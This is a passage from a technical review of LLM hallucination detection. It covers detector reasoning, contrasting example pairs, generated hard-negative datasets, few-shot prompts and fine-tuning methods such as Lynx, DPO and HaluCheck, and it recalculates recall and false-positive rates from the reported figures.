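The reasoning models gained about twice as much on average as the ordinary models, and Eliav and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are better at following detailed steps. Much of the difference comes from summaries, where QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 started at only 70% and 71% accuracy, while all four ordinary models started at about 78%. The guidance raised QwQ to 80% and DeepSeek-R1 to 77%, so it may mainly have fixed a weakness in those two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only one point on average and got worse at checking answers to questions.

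These results favour guided steps, whereas FINAL's favour free reasoning. One possible reason is that a model working in a single pass has the whole text in view when it checks each claim, so it can notice a broken link between two claims. Another is that Eliav and colleagues used newer models. The two studies also scored different tasks, so comparing them can't settle which reason matters more. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the guided models missed fewer errors or raised fewer false alarms. A rule that rejects a text for one unsupported claim could easily make a detector flag more texts.

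### More reasoning in a newer model

Verma's test of legal citations gives clearer evidence because it reports recall and false alarms separately. Verma ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high", and at each setting used both the original prompt and the stricter one that tells the model to check the cited page. The table gives recall on wrong pages, then the false-positive rate, with d′ in brackets.

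| Reasoning effort and prompt | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| None, original prompt | 48.5%, 15.6% (0.97) | 64.0%, 14.6% (1.41) |
| High, original prompt | 59.8%, 13.1% (1.37) | 82.0%, 14.4% (1.98) |
| None, strict prompt | 66.3%, 22.6% (1.17) | 91.0%, 24.2% (2.04) |
| High, strict prompt | 73.2%, 19.5% (1.48) | 89.0%, 21.1% (2.03) |

With the original prompt, discrimination improved on briefs as well as court opinions. The gain was larger on briefs, where recall rose by 18 points while false alarms barely changed. At the rates for opinions, if a firm checked 1,000 citations, 50 of them with the wrong page, GPT-5.4 would catch about 30 of the errors instead of 24 and raise about 124 false alarms instead of 148.

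The strict prompt raised recall more than reasoning did, but it also added many false alarms. Using both gave the best discrimination on opinions. On briefs, using both was no better than the strict prompt alone, although the briefs contain too few citations with page numbers to rule out a small benefit.

Reasoning barely changed recall on related cases from the same opinion (90.2% without it and 90.3% with it). It seems to have helped mostly when the detector had to compare a specific claim with a specific page.

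Even with high effort and the original prompt, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions and 18% in briefs. Its d′ on opinions was about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the same test. Verma varied reasoning effort only for GPT-5.4, so other models might gain more or less.

### When reasoning makes a detector flag less

Smaller models don't reliably gain from reasoning. Su and colleagues asked several models to mark the hallucinated spans in *RAGTruth*, with and without reasoning first. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 14B on summaries and on business descriptions that a model wrote from structured records. The last column is calculated from recall and precision.

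| Task | Recall | Precision | Sound characters marked per 100 hallucinated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, no reasoning | 36.2% | 28.0% | 93 |
| Summaries, with reasoning | 26.1% | 44.4% | 33 |
| Descriptions, no reasoning | 39.8% | 22.8% | 135 |
| Descriptions, with reasoning | 18.6% | 45.0% | 23 |

Reasoning made the model mark much less text, whether or not it was hallucinated. That could help users who get too many false alarms, but the share of hallucinated text that the model missed rose from 64% to 74% on summaries and from 60% to 81% on descriptions.

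Models that reason also differ greatly in how readily they flag text as hallucinated. On summaries, QwQ 32B found only 12% of the hallucinated text, at a precision of 51%, while GPT-5 found 68%, at a precision of 25%. The threshold for flagging therefore still needs checking when reasoning is turned on.

### The best of many attempts

In a pilot experiment, Su and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B several times on each text, with and without reasoning, and kept the attempt with the highest F1 against the true labels. With a single attempt, reasoning did not improve Qwen2.5's score and improved Qwen3's only slightly. As the number of attempts grew, the versions with reasoning scored much higher than those without.

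A detector in use couldn't achieve this gain, because choosing the best attempt requires the correct answer. The method can make even a useless detector look excellent. Suppose a detector reaches each verdict by flipping a coin. Its d′ is 0 because the flips contain no information about the text, but ten flips for the same text will include the right verdict at least once 99.9% of the time.

Varied attempts also raise the best score. Reasoning probably produces more varied attempts than answering directly, so some of the widening gap may come from variety alone. A user without the labels would need another way to choose a verdict. Taking the most common one helps only if the model is right more often than wrong on that text, and flagging a text whenever any attempt flags it will also cause more false alarms.

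The pilot shows that the models could sometimes produce a correct list even when their typical attempt was wrong. Su and colleagues took this as a reason to train models with rewards for marking the right spans. The labels are available during training, so scoring many attempts against them is legitimate.

### Reasoning by the model that writes the text

The reasoning discussed so far is the detector's. The model that writes the text can also reason, and this can make its errors harder to detect using signals from that model. These signals include the probability it gave to its words, its internal activity, the certainty it reports, and how much its answers to the same question vary.

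Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested eight of these methods on four open models, using three ways of prompting the writer to reason. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%). If the changes were random, it would fall about half the time, so the count alone shows only a modest tendency.

One of their examples shows how the damage can happen. A model gave a wrong answer to a question about Walter Matthau's first film. With a reasoning prompt, it added that the answer was based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its reported certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. When the researchers sampled more answers, a few gave the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, so a detector that compares repeated answers could still detect the disagreement.

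Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods in which a model evaluates its own answer suffer most and that consistency-based methods are more robust, but their counts support this only roughly. AUROC fell in 68 of 96 comparisons for one self-evaluation method and in 48 and 56 for two consistency methods, but in only 41 for a score based on the model's attention, an internal signal.

Reasoning may reduce missed errors even when it makes detection worse, because the model writing the text also makes fewer errors. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B answered 19% of questions wrong without reasoning and 8% with it. The AUROC for detecting those errors from its answer probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Assuming scores for correct and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector that flagged 10% of correct answers in both cases would miss about 103 errors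 per 1,000 questions without reasoning and 51 with it.

So there is little reason here to stop the writer from reasoning. But Cheng and colleagues also found that reasoning shifts the detectors' scores, often towards "not hallucinated". Someone who set a threshold on answers written without reasoning should reset it after turning reasoning on, or the detector may miss more of the remaining errors.

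## Making contrasting examples and using them in prompts

A prompt can contain worked examples of errors as well as instructions. For near-match errors, the most promising kind of example is a contrasting pair, in which two texts differ in a single detail and the source supports only one of them.

An unrelated wrong answer differs from a right one in subject, vocabulary, length and tone. A detector can use any of these to tell them apart without reading the source closely, which is one reason Verma's models caught nearly every citation to an unrelated case. The two texts in a contrasting pair have the same topic and style, so a detector that relies only on those gives both the same verdict and gets exactly one right. Its balanced accuracy is then 50% and its d′ is 0, and it can only do better by using the detail that changed.

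### Four pairs from one sentence

This example uses an invented source sentence: "In March, the town library bought 40 microscopes from Zeiss and lent them to three local schools." It supports the claim "The library bought 40 microscopes from Zeiss and lent them to schools." Each row below changes one detail of that claim.

| Change | Unsupported version | What the source has |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The library bought **60** microscopes from Zeiss and lent them to schools. | 40 microscopes |
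| Name | The library bought 40 microscopes from **Leica** and lent them to schools. | Zeiss |
| Relation | The library bought 40 microscopes from Zeiss and **sold** them to schools. | The library lent them |
| True addition | The library bought 40 microscopes from **the German company** Zeiss and lent them to schools. | Nothing about where Zeiss is from |

A model can check the number, name and relation only against the source, because it did not learn about this library in training. A famous event would make a worse example, since a model could spot a wrong date for the Moon landing from memory.

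The added detail in the last row is true, so this pair shows the detector that a true claim still needs support from the source. GPT-4o missed this kind of error more than any other on FINAL. A developer can also make the pair by editing the source. If the source sentence contained "the German company Zeiss", it would support the claim. The claim is true in both cases, so knowing about Zeiss doesn't help the detector tell them apart.

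If the edited version is always wrong, a detector could learn to treat any change of wording as an error. The set therefore also needs edits that introduce no error, such as "Three schools borrowed 40 Zeiss microscopes from the library."

### Ways to produce the edits

The simplest method is a rule-based swap, in which a program finds a number, date or name and replaces it with another of the same type. This takes little computation, and the developer knows exactly which words changed. But it can't easily change the relation between two things, and it can produce odd text, such as a man's name followed by "she".

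A language model can make a wider range of edits. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write 30,000 hallucinated texts. For questions, they gave it the right answer and examples of several kinds of mistake, and asked for a plausible wrong answer. One of the examples changes "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question, and in a second prompt they asked it to pick the correct one. Since both were wrong, it tended to pick the more convincing one, and its pick went into the dataset. Li and colleagues warn that the results still need quality control, because they depend on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions.

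A developer can also keep the claim fixed and write the document around it, an approach that goes back to MiniCheck, a detector from 2024. For the claim "The library lent the schools microscopes that it had bought in March," one sentence of the document could give the month of the purchase and another could report the loan, so that the claim needs both. Deleting either sentence removes the support but leaves a document on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary, so the detector can't judge the claim correctly by topic alone. The developer has to make sure that no other sentence supplies the missing fact.

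*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) explains that MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 write hallucinated examples because there was too little labelled data. In the paper's comparison on four datasets, a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters averaged 73.5% balanced accuracy on whole summaries, not far below GPT-4o's 77.4% with its best prompt. Generated examples can evidently train a useful small detector, although this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how MiniCheck's documents were built.

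### Prompted answers that aren't pairs

Some generated datasets contain both right and wrong answers without matching them detail by detail. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PALE, a system that generates data this way. It uses one prompt to request a made-up answer to a question from a "mature hallucination generator", and another to request a detailed answer to the same question from a helpful assistant. The two answers can therefore differ in length, tone and much of their content.

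PALE runs these answers through a model instead of putting them in a prompt. It records the model's internal activity for each answer, then fits one bell-shaped distribution to the activity for truthful answers and another to the activity for made-up ones. It scores a new answer by comparing its distance from the two distributions. Using both kinds of example gave an AUROC that was on average 11.7% higher than using truthful answers alone and 39.0% higher than using made-up ones alone.

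PALE had the highest AUROC on all four question sets with two of the models tested, but on only two of the four with a Llama model. With Llama, it scored 73% on TruthfulQA, compared with 82% for asking the model to assess its own answer. It scored 58% on CoQA, where six of the eleven other methods did better. The paper reports that PALE led HaloScope, a similar method, by 6.5% on TruthfulQA with Llama, but its table shows 73.2% and 70.2%, a lead of three percentage points.

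PALE was tested on answers from ordinary prompts, so the different writing styles of the two prompts can't explain its successes. Those styles may have hurt its performance, though, by teaching it differences that don't occur in ordinary answers. The tests also provide little evidence about near-match errors, because an answer counted as truthful if its automatic similarity score against the reference answer was high enough, and an answer with one wrong digit could pass.

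### Bad edits, bad labels and giveaway style

An edit can affect more of the text than intended. If a summary's first sentence changes from 40 microscopes to 60 but its last sentence still mentions "all 40", a detector can find the error without reading the source. A model may also reword nearby phrases while changing a number. A program can catch this by comparing the two versions word by word and rejecting any pair with an unplanned difference. Someone also has to check whether the rest of the text is still consistent with the edit.

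An edit may not create an error. Changing "lent" to "loaned" leaves the claim supported, and some changes are open to interpretation. In one example from FINAL, the summary described the astronaut Chris Hadfield leaving the International Space Station, while the source reported only that "the time came for his departure". Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 181 examples with similar ambiguities. The supposedly correct version can also contain an error, as many of the "consistent" summaries used to build FINAL did. A pair built on such a version would teach a detector to accept the error.

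Wrong labels become a bigger problem if a developer keeps only the examples that a judge fails to flag. Suppose a model writes 1,000 edits, all labeled as errors, but 100 of them are harmless. The judge catches 720 of the 900 real errors and misses 180. It also correctly passes 95 of the harmless edits. The developer now has 275 "hard" examples, and 95 of them (35%) have the wrong label, up from 10% before the selection. This higher share of wrong labels also matters when developers rank examples by difficulty for training.

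The writing style of an edit can also reveal which version is wrong. *HaluEval*'s prompt let the wrong answer be about five words longer than the right one, so length alone may reveal some of the wrong answers. To test for such traces, a developer can show a detector both versions without the source and ask which one is false. If the facts are invented, the detector should be right about half the time. A clearly higher score means the style reveals the answer. This test doesn't work with well-known facts, because the detector may already know which version is true.

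### Checking labels by running the code

Computer code allows a much stronger check on labels. In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) took pieces of real code from GitHub and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 change one element in each: a method name, a parameter, a variable or an import (a line that loads a software library). One invented method, `df.remove_nulls()`, would look normal to many programmers, but a program that calls it stops with an error.

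They ran both versions of each file in an isolated environment and kept a pair only if the original ran without errors and the altered version failed with the expected type of error. Three experts then reviewed the 1,957 pairs that passed. They rejected six and revised the altered version in 207, for example to make it more plausible, and the revised pairs had to pass the same check again. The reviewers could reject a pair if a leftover comment or odd formatting revealed which version was altered. But they could already see which version that was, so their review is weaker evidence that no such clues remained than a blind test would be.

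Running the code also helps exclude harmless edits. Many Python functions accept unknown parameters without an error, so an invented parameter often has no effect that the check can detect. The final benchmark has only 22 Python examples with invented parameters.

To score a judge, Erfanian and colleagues showed it the two versions in each pair separately and counted the pair as correct only if the judge accepted the right version and rejected the wrong one. A judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0% on this measure, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. They tested four judges on about 40,000 unverified pairs and eight on the final 1,951 pairs. Only GPT-5.2-Codex was in both tests.

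| Changed element | GPT-5.2-Codex before verification | GPT-5.2-Codex on the final benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Import | 56% | 75% |
| Method | 77% | 93% |
| Parameter | 65% | 87% |
| Variable | 90% | 96% |

GPT-5.2-Codex was the best of the four early judges. The weakest, GLM-4.7, scored between 17% and 42%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best judge on the final benchmark and got 92.1% of the pairs right. It rejected 93.8% of the wrong versions and accepted 98.2% of the right ones.

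The two columns come from different sets of code, and Erfanian and colleagues advise reading them separately. The final set includes only files that can run on their own, about 5% of those collected, which may be easier to judge. But it also favours pairs that the early judges, including GPT-5.2-Codex, had misjudged, which should have lowered that model's scores. Its scores rose anyway. This could be because many of the early "mistakes" were actually wrong labels, but the rise doesn't prove it.

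Most text can't be tested by running it, as code can. If the source is a database record or a price list, a program can at least confirm that the changed value differs from the recorded one. For other text, people have to check the labels.

### Examples from other documents

Adding examples to a prompt, known as few-shot prompting, had mixed effects on FINAL. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used three example articles, with summaries that contained two errors, four errors and no errors. In each cell below, the first figure is recall and the second is the number of wrong reports per 100 real errors, calculated from recall and precision.

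| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35%, 15 | 56%, 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26%, 7 | 44%, 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49%, 58 | 39%, 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53%, 53 | 48%, 36 |
| Average | 41%, 33 | 47%, 28 |

Average recall rose from 41% to 47%, but it rose for only two models and fell for the other two. With examples, GPT-4o and Claude, which had reported few errors, reported more, while Gemini and Llama, which had reported many, reported fewer. The examples may have shown the models how many errors to expect, which would mostly move their thresholds for reporting an error. The models probably also got somewhat better at telling errors from correct text, since average recall rose while wrong reports fell. Free reasoning without examples had raised average recall more, to 57%.

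The three examples also each came from a different article, so they were not contrasting pairs. FINAL therefore doesn't show whether pairs would have worked better.

In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples given to judges of mental-health chatbots. In this setting, a hallucination can be an invented drug or a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist. Their tables report F1 but not recall or false alarms.

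| Judge and dataset | 0 examples | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, public dataset | 0.230 | 0.280 | 0.394 | 0.445 | 0.516 |
| GPT-4o, public dataset | 0.093 | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.282 | 0.290 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the researchers' dataset | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4o, the researchers' dataset | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.148 |

GPT-5's F1 rose with every step and showed no sign of levelling off at eight examples, but this doesn't establish that GPT-5 got better at telling sound replies from hallucinated ones. The figures below assume that half of the 486 replies in this test were hallucinated, which fits the number of hallucinations in the dataset. An F1 of 0.516 could mean that GPT-5 caught 35% of the hallucinations with no false alarms, or that it flagged 53% of all replies at random. Its recall must have risen, because its earlier F1 of 0.230 corresponds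 to a recall of only 13–15% if it did no worse than chance. A detector that flagged every reply would have an F1 of 0.667, higher than any in the table.

On the researchers' own dataset, which was also half hallucinated, examples made little difference. GPT-4 Turbo's best F1 there means it missed nearly nine in ten hallucinations. Hussain and colleagues didn't report how well GPT-5 detected hallucinations on this dataset when given examples, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from the data and how much from the model.

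### Marked errors from the same document

Examples helped more when they were based on the same document as the text under review. FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues' method, gives the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. Each annotation includes the faulty words, the relevant part of the article and a label of unwanted, benign or questionable.

They tested it on *FaithBench*, which has ten summaries of each of 75 articles. The judge saw nine marked summaries and assessed the tenth. With these examples, o3-mini at high reasoning effort reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% with the best prompt that had no examples. The table counts only summaries labelled unwanted or consistent, and its first row is calculated from the reported balanced accuracy and F1.

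| Prompt for o3-mini | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 44% | 6% | 1.38 |
| Nine marked summaries | 81% | 13% | 2.00 |

The marked summaries lowered the threshold and improved discrimination. Lowering the threshold alone, to the same 13% false-positive rate, would have raised recall to about 61%, so slightly more than half of the 37-point gain came from better discrimination. Tamber and colleagues also found that recall rose clearly as they added examples, while false positives rose slightly.

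The marks did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 60.8% with them and 60.9% with the best prompt without them. The gains for o3-mini were smaller on *RAGTruth* than on *FaithBench*, at 4 to 10 points depending on the task. *FaithBench* may have left more room for improvement because it contains articles on which earlier detectors often disagreed.

FaithJudge still often missed true additions, which *FaithBench* labels "benign". It flagged only 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst error was benign, even though the marks in its prompt covered such errors. Missing these additions may be acceptable to a reader who only cares whether a summary is true, but not to a company that needs every detail to come from its own documents.

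FaithJudge needs people to mark errors for each document because the marks show which passages of that document other writers misread and what those passages actually support. If several models make the same mistake, the judge may only need to recognise a marked error when it appears again. Marks on an article about an election don't help in this way with an article about a flood. The method therefore suits the use Tamber and colleagues built it for, a leaderboard where new models keep summarising the same articles, but not a detector that receives new articles every day.

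This method could also suit a company whose chatbot answers thousands of questions from one policy document. Staff could mark the errors in a few dozen replies, then update the marks whenever the policy changes. They should measure recall separately for errors that don't appear in the marked replies. If recall doesn't improve for those errors, the examples are helping the detector recognise known mistakes rather than check replies against the policy more accurately.

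### Showing the judge a correct answer

A prompt can also contrast the text under review with a correct version of the same text. When Li and colleagues tried this in *HaluEval*, ChatGPT's accuracy fell on all three tasks: from 62.6% to 49.2% on answers to questions, from 72.4% to 68.7% on dialogue, and from 58.5% to 49.5% on summaries. Random guessing would give about 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that the right and wrong texts were so similar that they confused the model.

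They describe the test only briefly, and it used a model from 2023. Kumar and colleagues' judge did well on questions from the same benchmark when given a correct answer, so the drop probably reflects the 2023 model or its prompt more than the idea of contrast. A correct version of the text is also rarely available in ordinary use, because a system that had one could use it instead.

Contrasting pairs in a prompt differ from what *HaluEval* tested because they come from texts other than the one being checked, and the prompt explains which version is wrong and why. *HaluEval*'s result is therefore weak evidence against them.

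### Putting pairs into a prompt

For the microscope sentence, the examples might look like this:

> Source: In March, the town library bought 40 microscopes from Zeiss and lent them to three local schools.
>
> Text A: The library bought 40 microscopes from Zeiss and lent them to schools. Errors: none.
>
> Text B: The library bought 40 microscopes from Zeiss and sold them to schools. Errors: "sold". The source has "lent".
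>
> Text C: The library bought 40 microscopes from the German company Zeiss and lent them to schools. Errors: "German". The source doesn't mention where the company is from.
>
> Text D: Three schools borrowed 40 Zeiss microscopes from the library. Errors: none.

Half of these texts are correct, which should make the detector less likely to learn to flag an error every time. Text D shows that different wording can still be correct. The order of the texts should vary between sources so that position doesn't reveal the answer.

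None of these studies compared contrasting pairs with the same number of unrelated examples in a prompt, so the case for pairs rests mainly on the argument about what a detector can learn from them. A developer can test whether pairs work better by using three prompts with the same instructions: one with no examples, one with two pairs, and one with four texts from different sources, two of which are sound. The test texts should come from sources that appear in none of the prompts and include both near-match errors and sound text. If pairs raise recall but not d′, a lower threshold would also raise recall, without a longer prompt.

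## Fine-tuning a detector on hard examples

Examples in a prompt have to be sent again with every text. A developer can instead fine-tune the detector, which means continuing its training on labelled examples, so that the prompt no longer has to include them.

### Training on the right verdict

In supervised fine-tuning, each example has an input (the source, the question and the answer to check) and the correct output, such as "supported" or "unsupported". Training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct output. The loss is 0.11 when p is 90% and 2.30 when p is 10%. Training on an error the model misses therefore changes the model much more than training on one it already catches, which is the main argument for using hard negatives.

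The mix of labels also matters, because if nine in ten training examples contain hallucinations, the model can lower its loss just by flagging nearly everything.

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) trained an early detector of this type, *Lynx*, at the company Patronus AI. They took 600 examples each from *RAGTruth* and three question-answering datasets, CovidQA, PubMedQA and DROP, the last of which often requires counting or comparing. GPT-4o altered half of the answers so that each still looked valid but contradicted its source. In a similar example from their test set, a football report lists a 42-yard field goal by the Chiefs and a 41-yard one by the Rams, and the altered answer names the Rams as the team with the longest kick. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for every label, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 to write such an explanation before its verdict.

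The table shows accuracy on HaluBench, the researchers' test set. The last column is for a version with 2,000 *RAGTruth* examples added to its training data.

| Dataset | Untrained Llama 3 70B | Lynx 70B | With more *RAGTruth* data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 69.4% | 86.4% | 85.3% |
| CovidQA | 85.0% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| PubMedQA | 82.6% | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| FinanceBench | 72.7% | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| HaluEval | 87.0% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
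| *RAGTruth* | 83.8% | 80.2% | 85.8% |

Lynx improved most on the datasets where GPT-4o had altered the test answers in the same way as the training answers. It got worse on *RAGTruth*, where the errors occurred naturally in model-written answers. Only 160 of the 900 *RAGTruth* answers contain a hallucination, so a detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 82.2%, two points higher than Lynx. Adding natural errors to the training data fixed this without reducing performance much on the other datasets.

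Lynx's results on FinanceBench would be the best evidence that its training carries over to new material, but it may have been trained on that dataset. Ravi and colleagues list FinanceBench as a training source in their introduction but not in their detailed description. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), a later comparison, treats it as training data and omits Lynx's results on it and on DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA. Ravi and colleagues also report only accuracy, so it isn't clear whether Lynx missed fewer errors.

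### Training on preferences

Preference training uses pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. For one pair, the loss is:

L = −log σ( β × [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

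| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The prompt |
| y_w, y_l | The preferred output and the rejected one |
| π_θ(y \| x) | The probability that the model in training gives to output y after prompt x |
| π_ref(y \| x) | The same probability from a frozen copy of the starting model |
| β | A setting that controls how far the model may move from that copy, often 0.1 |
| σ(z) | The logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 |

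Suppose the prompt contains the microscope sentence and the claim that the library sold the microscopes to schools. The preferred output is "unsupported" and the rejected one is "supported". Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "unsupported" and halves that of "supported", the bracket becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63.

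Each training step makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely. Pairs that the model has so far moved in the wrong direction get more weight. This weight depends on how far the model has moved from its frozen copy, not on whether its verdict is right. At the start the model has not moved, so an obvious error and a near-match error get the same weight, unlike in supervised training. That is a reason to choose hard pairs in advance.

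Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, found a related problem in models that work with images and text. With ordinary DPO, the models put too much emphasis on pairs that were easy to tell apart, which made it harder to suppress fine-grained hallucinations. To fix this, they gave hard pairs priority. They were training models to hallucinate less, not to detect hallucinations, so their work is only indirect support for training a detector on hard examples.

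A developer can also build the pair from two answers instead of two verdicts, for example "The library lent them to schools" and "The library sold them to schools". A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each word given the words before it. The two answers are identical before "lent" and "sold", so the probabilities of those earlier words cancel in the loss, and only the changed word and what follows it affect the training. With two unrelated answers, the text differs from the first word, and the model can learn to prefer one answer for its style.

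### How HaluCheck was built

Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, used answer pairs to train HaluCheck, a detector based on Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The prompt contains a source, a question and the task instruction. The correct answer is the preferred output, and a hallucinated answer is the rejected one. The model learns to favour correct answers, but it is tested on the slightly different task of judging a given answer.

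The 17,000 pairs come from *HaluEval* and *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a medical dataset built on PubMedQA. For *MedHallu*, a language model wrote wrong answers about as long as the right ones. Three other models then picked the more accurate answer without seeing the source, and the researchers preferred wrong answers that fooled at least one model. This makes the errors hard, but most aren't near-match errors, because 76% of the wrong answers are based on a misreading of the question.

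HaluCheck's developers ranked the hallucinated answers by difficulty using MiniCheck, which estimates the probability that a source supports a claim. Answers with higher scores counted as harder. For a question about whether an early round of chemotherapy helps against a cancer of the upper throat, "no" scored 24%, while a hallucinated answer that said the treatment plays a critical role in preventing the cancer's spread scored 43%. The developers dropped answers that scored below 25%, then trained the detector on the rest from easy to hard, an approach called curriculum learning.

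The paper is inconsistent about which scores mark easy cases. It says that a lower score means an easier case, but then says that training starts with easy cases that have high scores. Its algorithm sorts from low to high, so training probably began with the answers MiniCheck scored as least supported.

### Working out recall from F1 and precision

Pandit and colleagues report F1, precision and accuracy, but not recall. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives recall (R) from F1 and precision (P):

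R = F1 × P / (2P − F1)

For the untrained 3B model on *MedHallu*, this gives a recall of 0.499 × 0.696 / (1.392 − 0.499), or 39%. If half the answers in the test are hallucinated, the false-positive rate is R × (1 − P) / P, where R is recall and P is precision, which here is 17%. All the recall and false-positive figures below are calculated this way.

| Model and test | F1 | Precision | Recall (derived) | False-positive rate (derived) |
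|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, *MedHallu*, untrained | 0.499 | 0.696 | 39% | 17% |
| 3B, *MedHallu*, HaluCheck | 0.759 | 0.845 | 69% | 13% |
| 3B, *HaluEval*, untrained | 0.726 | 0.743 | 71% | 25% |
| 3B, *HaluEval*, HaluCheck | 0.753 | 0.857 | 67% | 11% |
| 1B, *MedHallu*, untrained | 0.108 | 0.406 | 6% | 9% |
| 1B, *MedHallu*, HaluCheck | 0.664 | 0.511 | 95% | 91% |
| 1B, *HaluEval*, untrained | 0.366 | 0.450 | 31% | 38% |
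| 1B, *HaluEval*, HaluCheck | 0.611 | 0.481 | 84% | 90% |

The 1B model went from flagging almost nothing on *MedHallu* to flagging almost everything. Its F1 rose sixfold, but its accuracy is only 53%, and a detector that flagged every answer would have a slightly higher F1 (0.667). On *HaluEval* its accuracy hardly changed, from 46.6% to 46.8%. Pandit and colleagues call the 1B model's *MedHallu* performance strong, but the derived figures don't support that.

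On *HaluEval*, the 3B model got better at distinguishing hallucinated text from correct text, with d′ rising from 1.24 to 1.66. But its threshold for flagging text also rose, so false alarms fell by more than half while misses rose slightly.

Some of these figures are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. The text gives the 1B model's F1 on *MedHallu* as 0.711, but the tables give 0.664. One table lists the 3B model's F1 on *HaluEval* as 0.733 instead of 0.753. The lower value fits the reported accuracy better and would mean a recall of 64%, so the rise in misses may be larger than it appears. The paper also gives the number of passes through the training data as four in one place and 25 in another.

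### Was it the training or the source?

The 3B model's rise from 39% to 69% on *MedHallu* may not reflect a large drop in misses, because the untrained model probably didn't see the source, while HaluCheck's prompt includes it. For five untrained models, including this one, the F1 and precision in *Teaching with Lies* exactly match the earlier *MedHallu* paper's results for models without the source.

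In *MedHallu*, Pandit and colleagues also tested the same untrained 3B model with the source. Its F1 was 0.734 and its precision 0.775, which gives a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Showing the model the source was therefore enough to match HaluCheck's recall without fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier test had 10,000 questions and the later one 1,000.

Training still seems to have helped. Compared with the untrained model that had the source, HaluCheck had a false-positive rate seven points lower and a d′ of 1.64 instead of 1.35. At the default threshold, this improvement reduced false alarms rather than misses. If the threshold were lowered until HaluCheck flagged 20% of correct answers, as the untrained model did, it should catch about 79% of the hallucinated ones.

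### Do hard examples and their order matter?

The clearest support for hard examples comes from a comparison with ordinary wrong answers, which a model gave when asked the question directly. With ordinary wrong answers as the rejected outputs, the 3B model had a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 18% on *MedHallu*. With the curated hallucinations, recall was higher, at 69%, and the false-positive rate was lower, at 13%. A different threshold can't explain both improvements, because it would move the two rates in the same direction.

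The evidence for training from easy to hard is weaker. Pandit and colleagues compared it with random order and report only F1.

| Model and test | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, *MedHallu* | 0.528 | 0.664 |
| 1B, *HaluEval* | 0.446 | 0.611 |
| 3B, *MedHallu* | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| 3B, *HaluEval* | 0.631 | 0.753 |

Random guessing can reproduce the 1B model's gain on *MedHallu*. Flagging 56% of the answers at random gives an F1 of 0.528, and flagging 99% at random gives 0.664. The 3B model's F1 of 0.759 is more promising because it is well above the score from flagging every answer. But a detector with the same d′ and a higher threshold would have an F1 of 0.694 if it caught 57% of the errors with 7% false positives. The training order may therefore have changed the threshold rather than the detector's ability to tell good answers from bad. Readers could check this if they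 had the precision for the random-order runs.

Dropping the easiest examples also had mixed effects. With the full range of MiniCheck scores, the 3B model had a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 7% on *MedHallu*. Without the answers scoring below 25%, both rates rose, to 69% and 13%, and d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.64. On *HaluEval*, dropping those answers raised d′ slightly. A developer short of time could reasonably skip the ranking and check labels instead.

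### New domains

A detector can learn patterns specific to one dataset instead of how to detect hallucinations. HaluCheck's developers also trained the 3B model on each dataset alone. Each table cell gives the derived recall, then the derived false-positive rate, with d′ in brackets.

| Training data | Tested on *MedHallu* | Tested on *HaluEval* |
|---|---|---|
| *MedHallu* only | 62%, 7% (1.74) | 69%, 50% (0.48) |
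| *HaluEval* only | 74%, 45% (0.77) | 79%, 21% (1.64) |
| Both | 69%, 13% (1.64) | 67%, 11% (1.66) |

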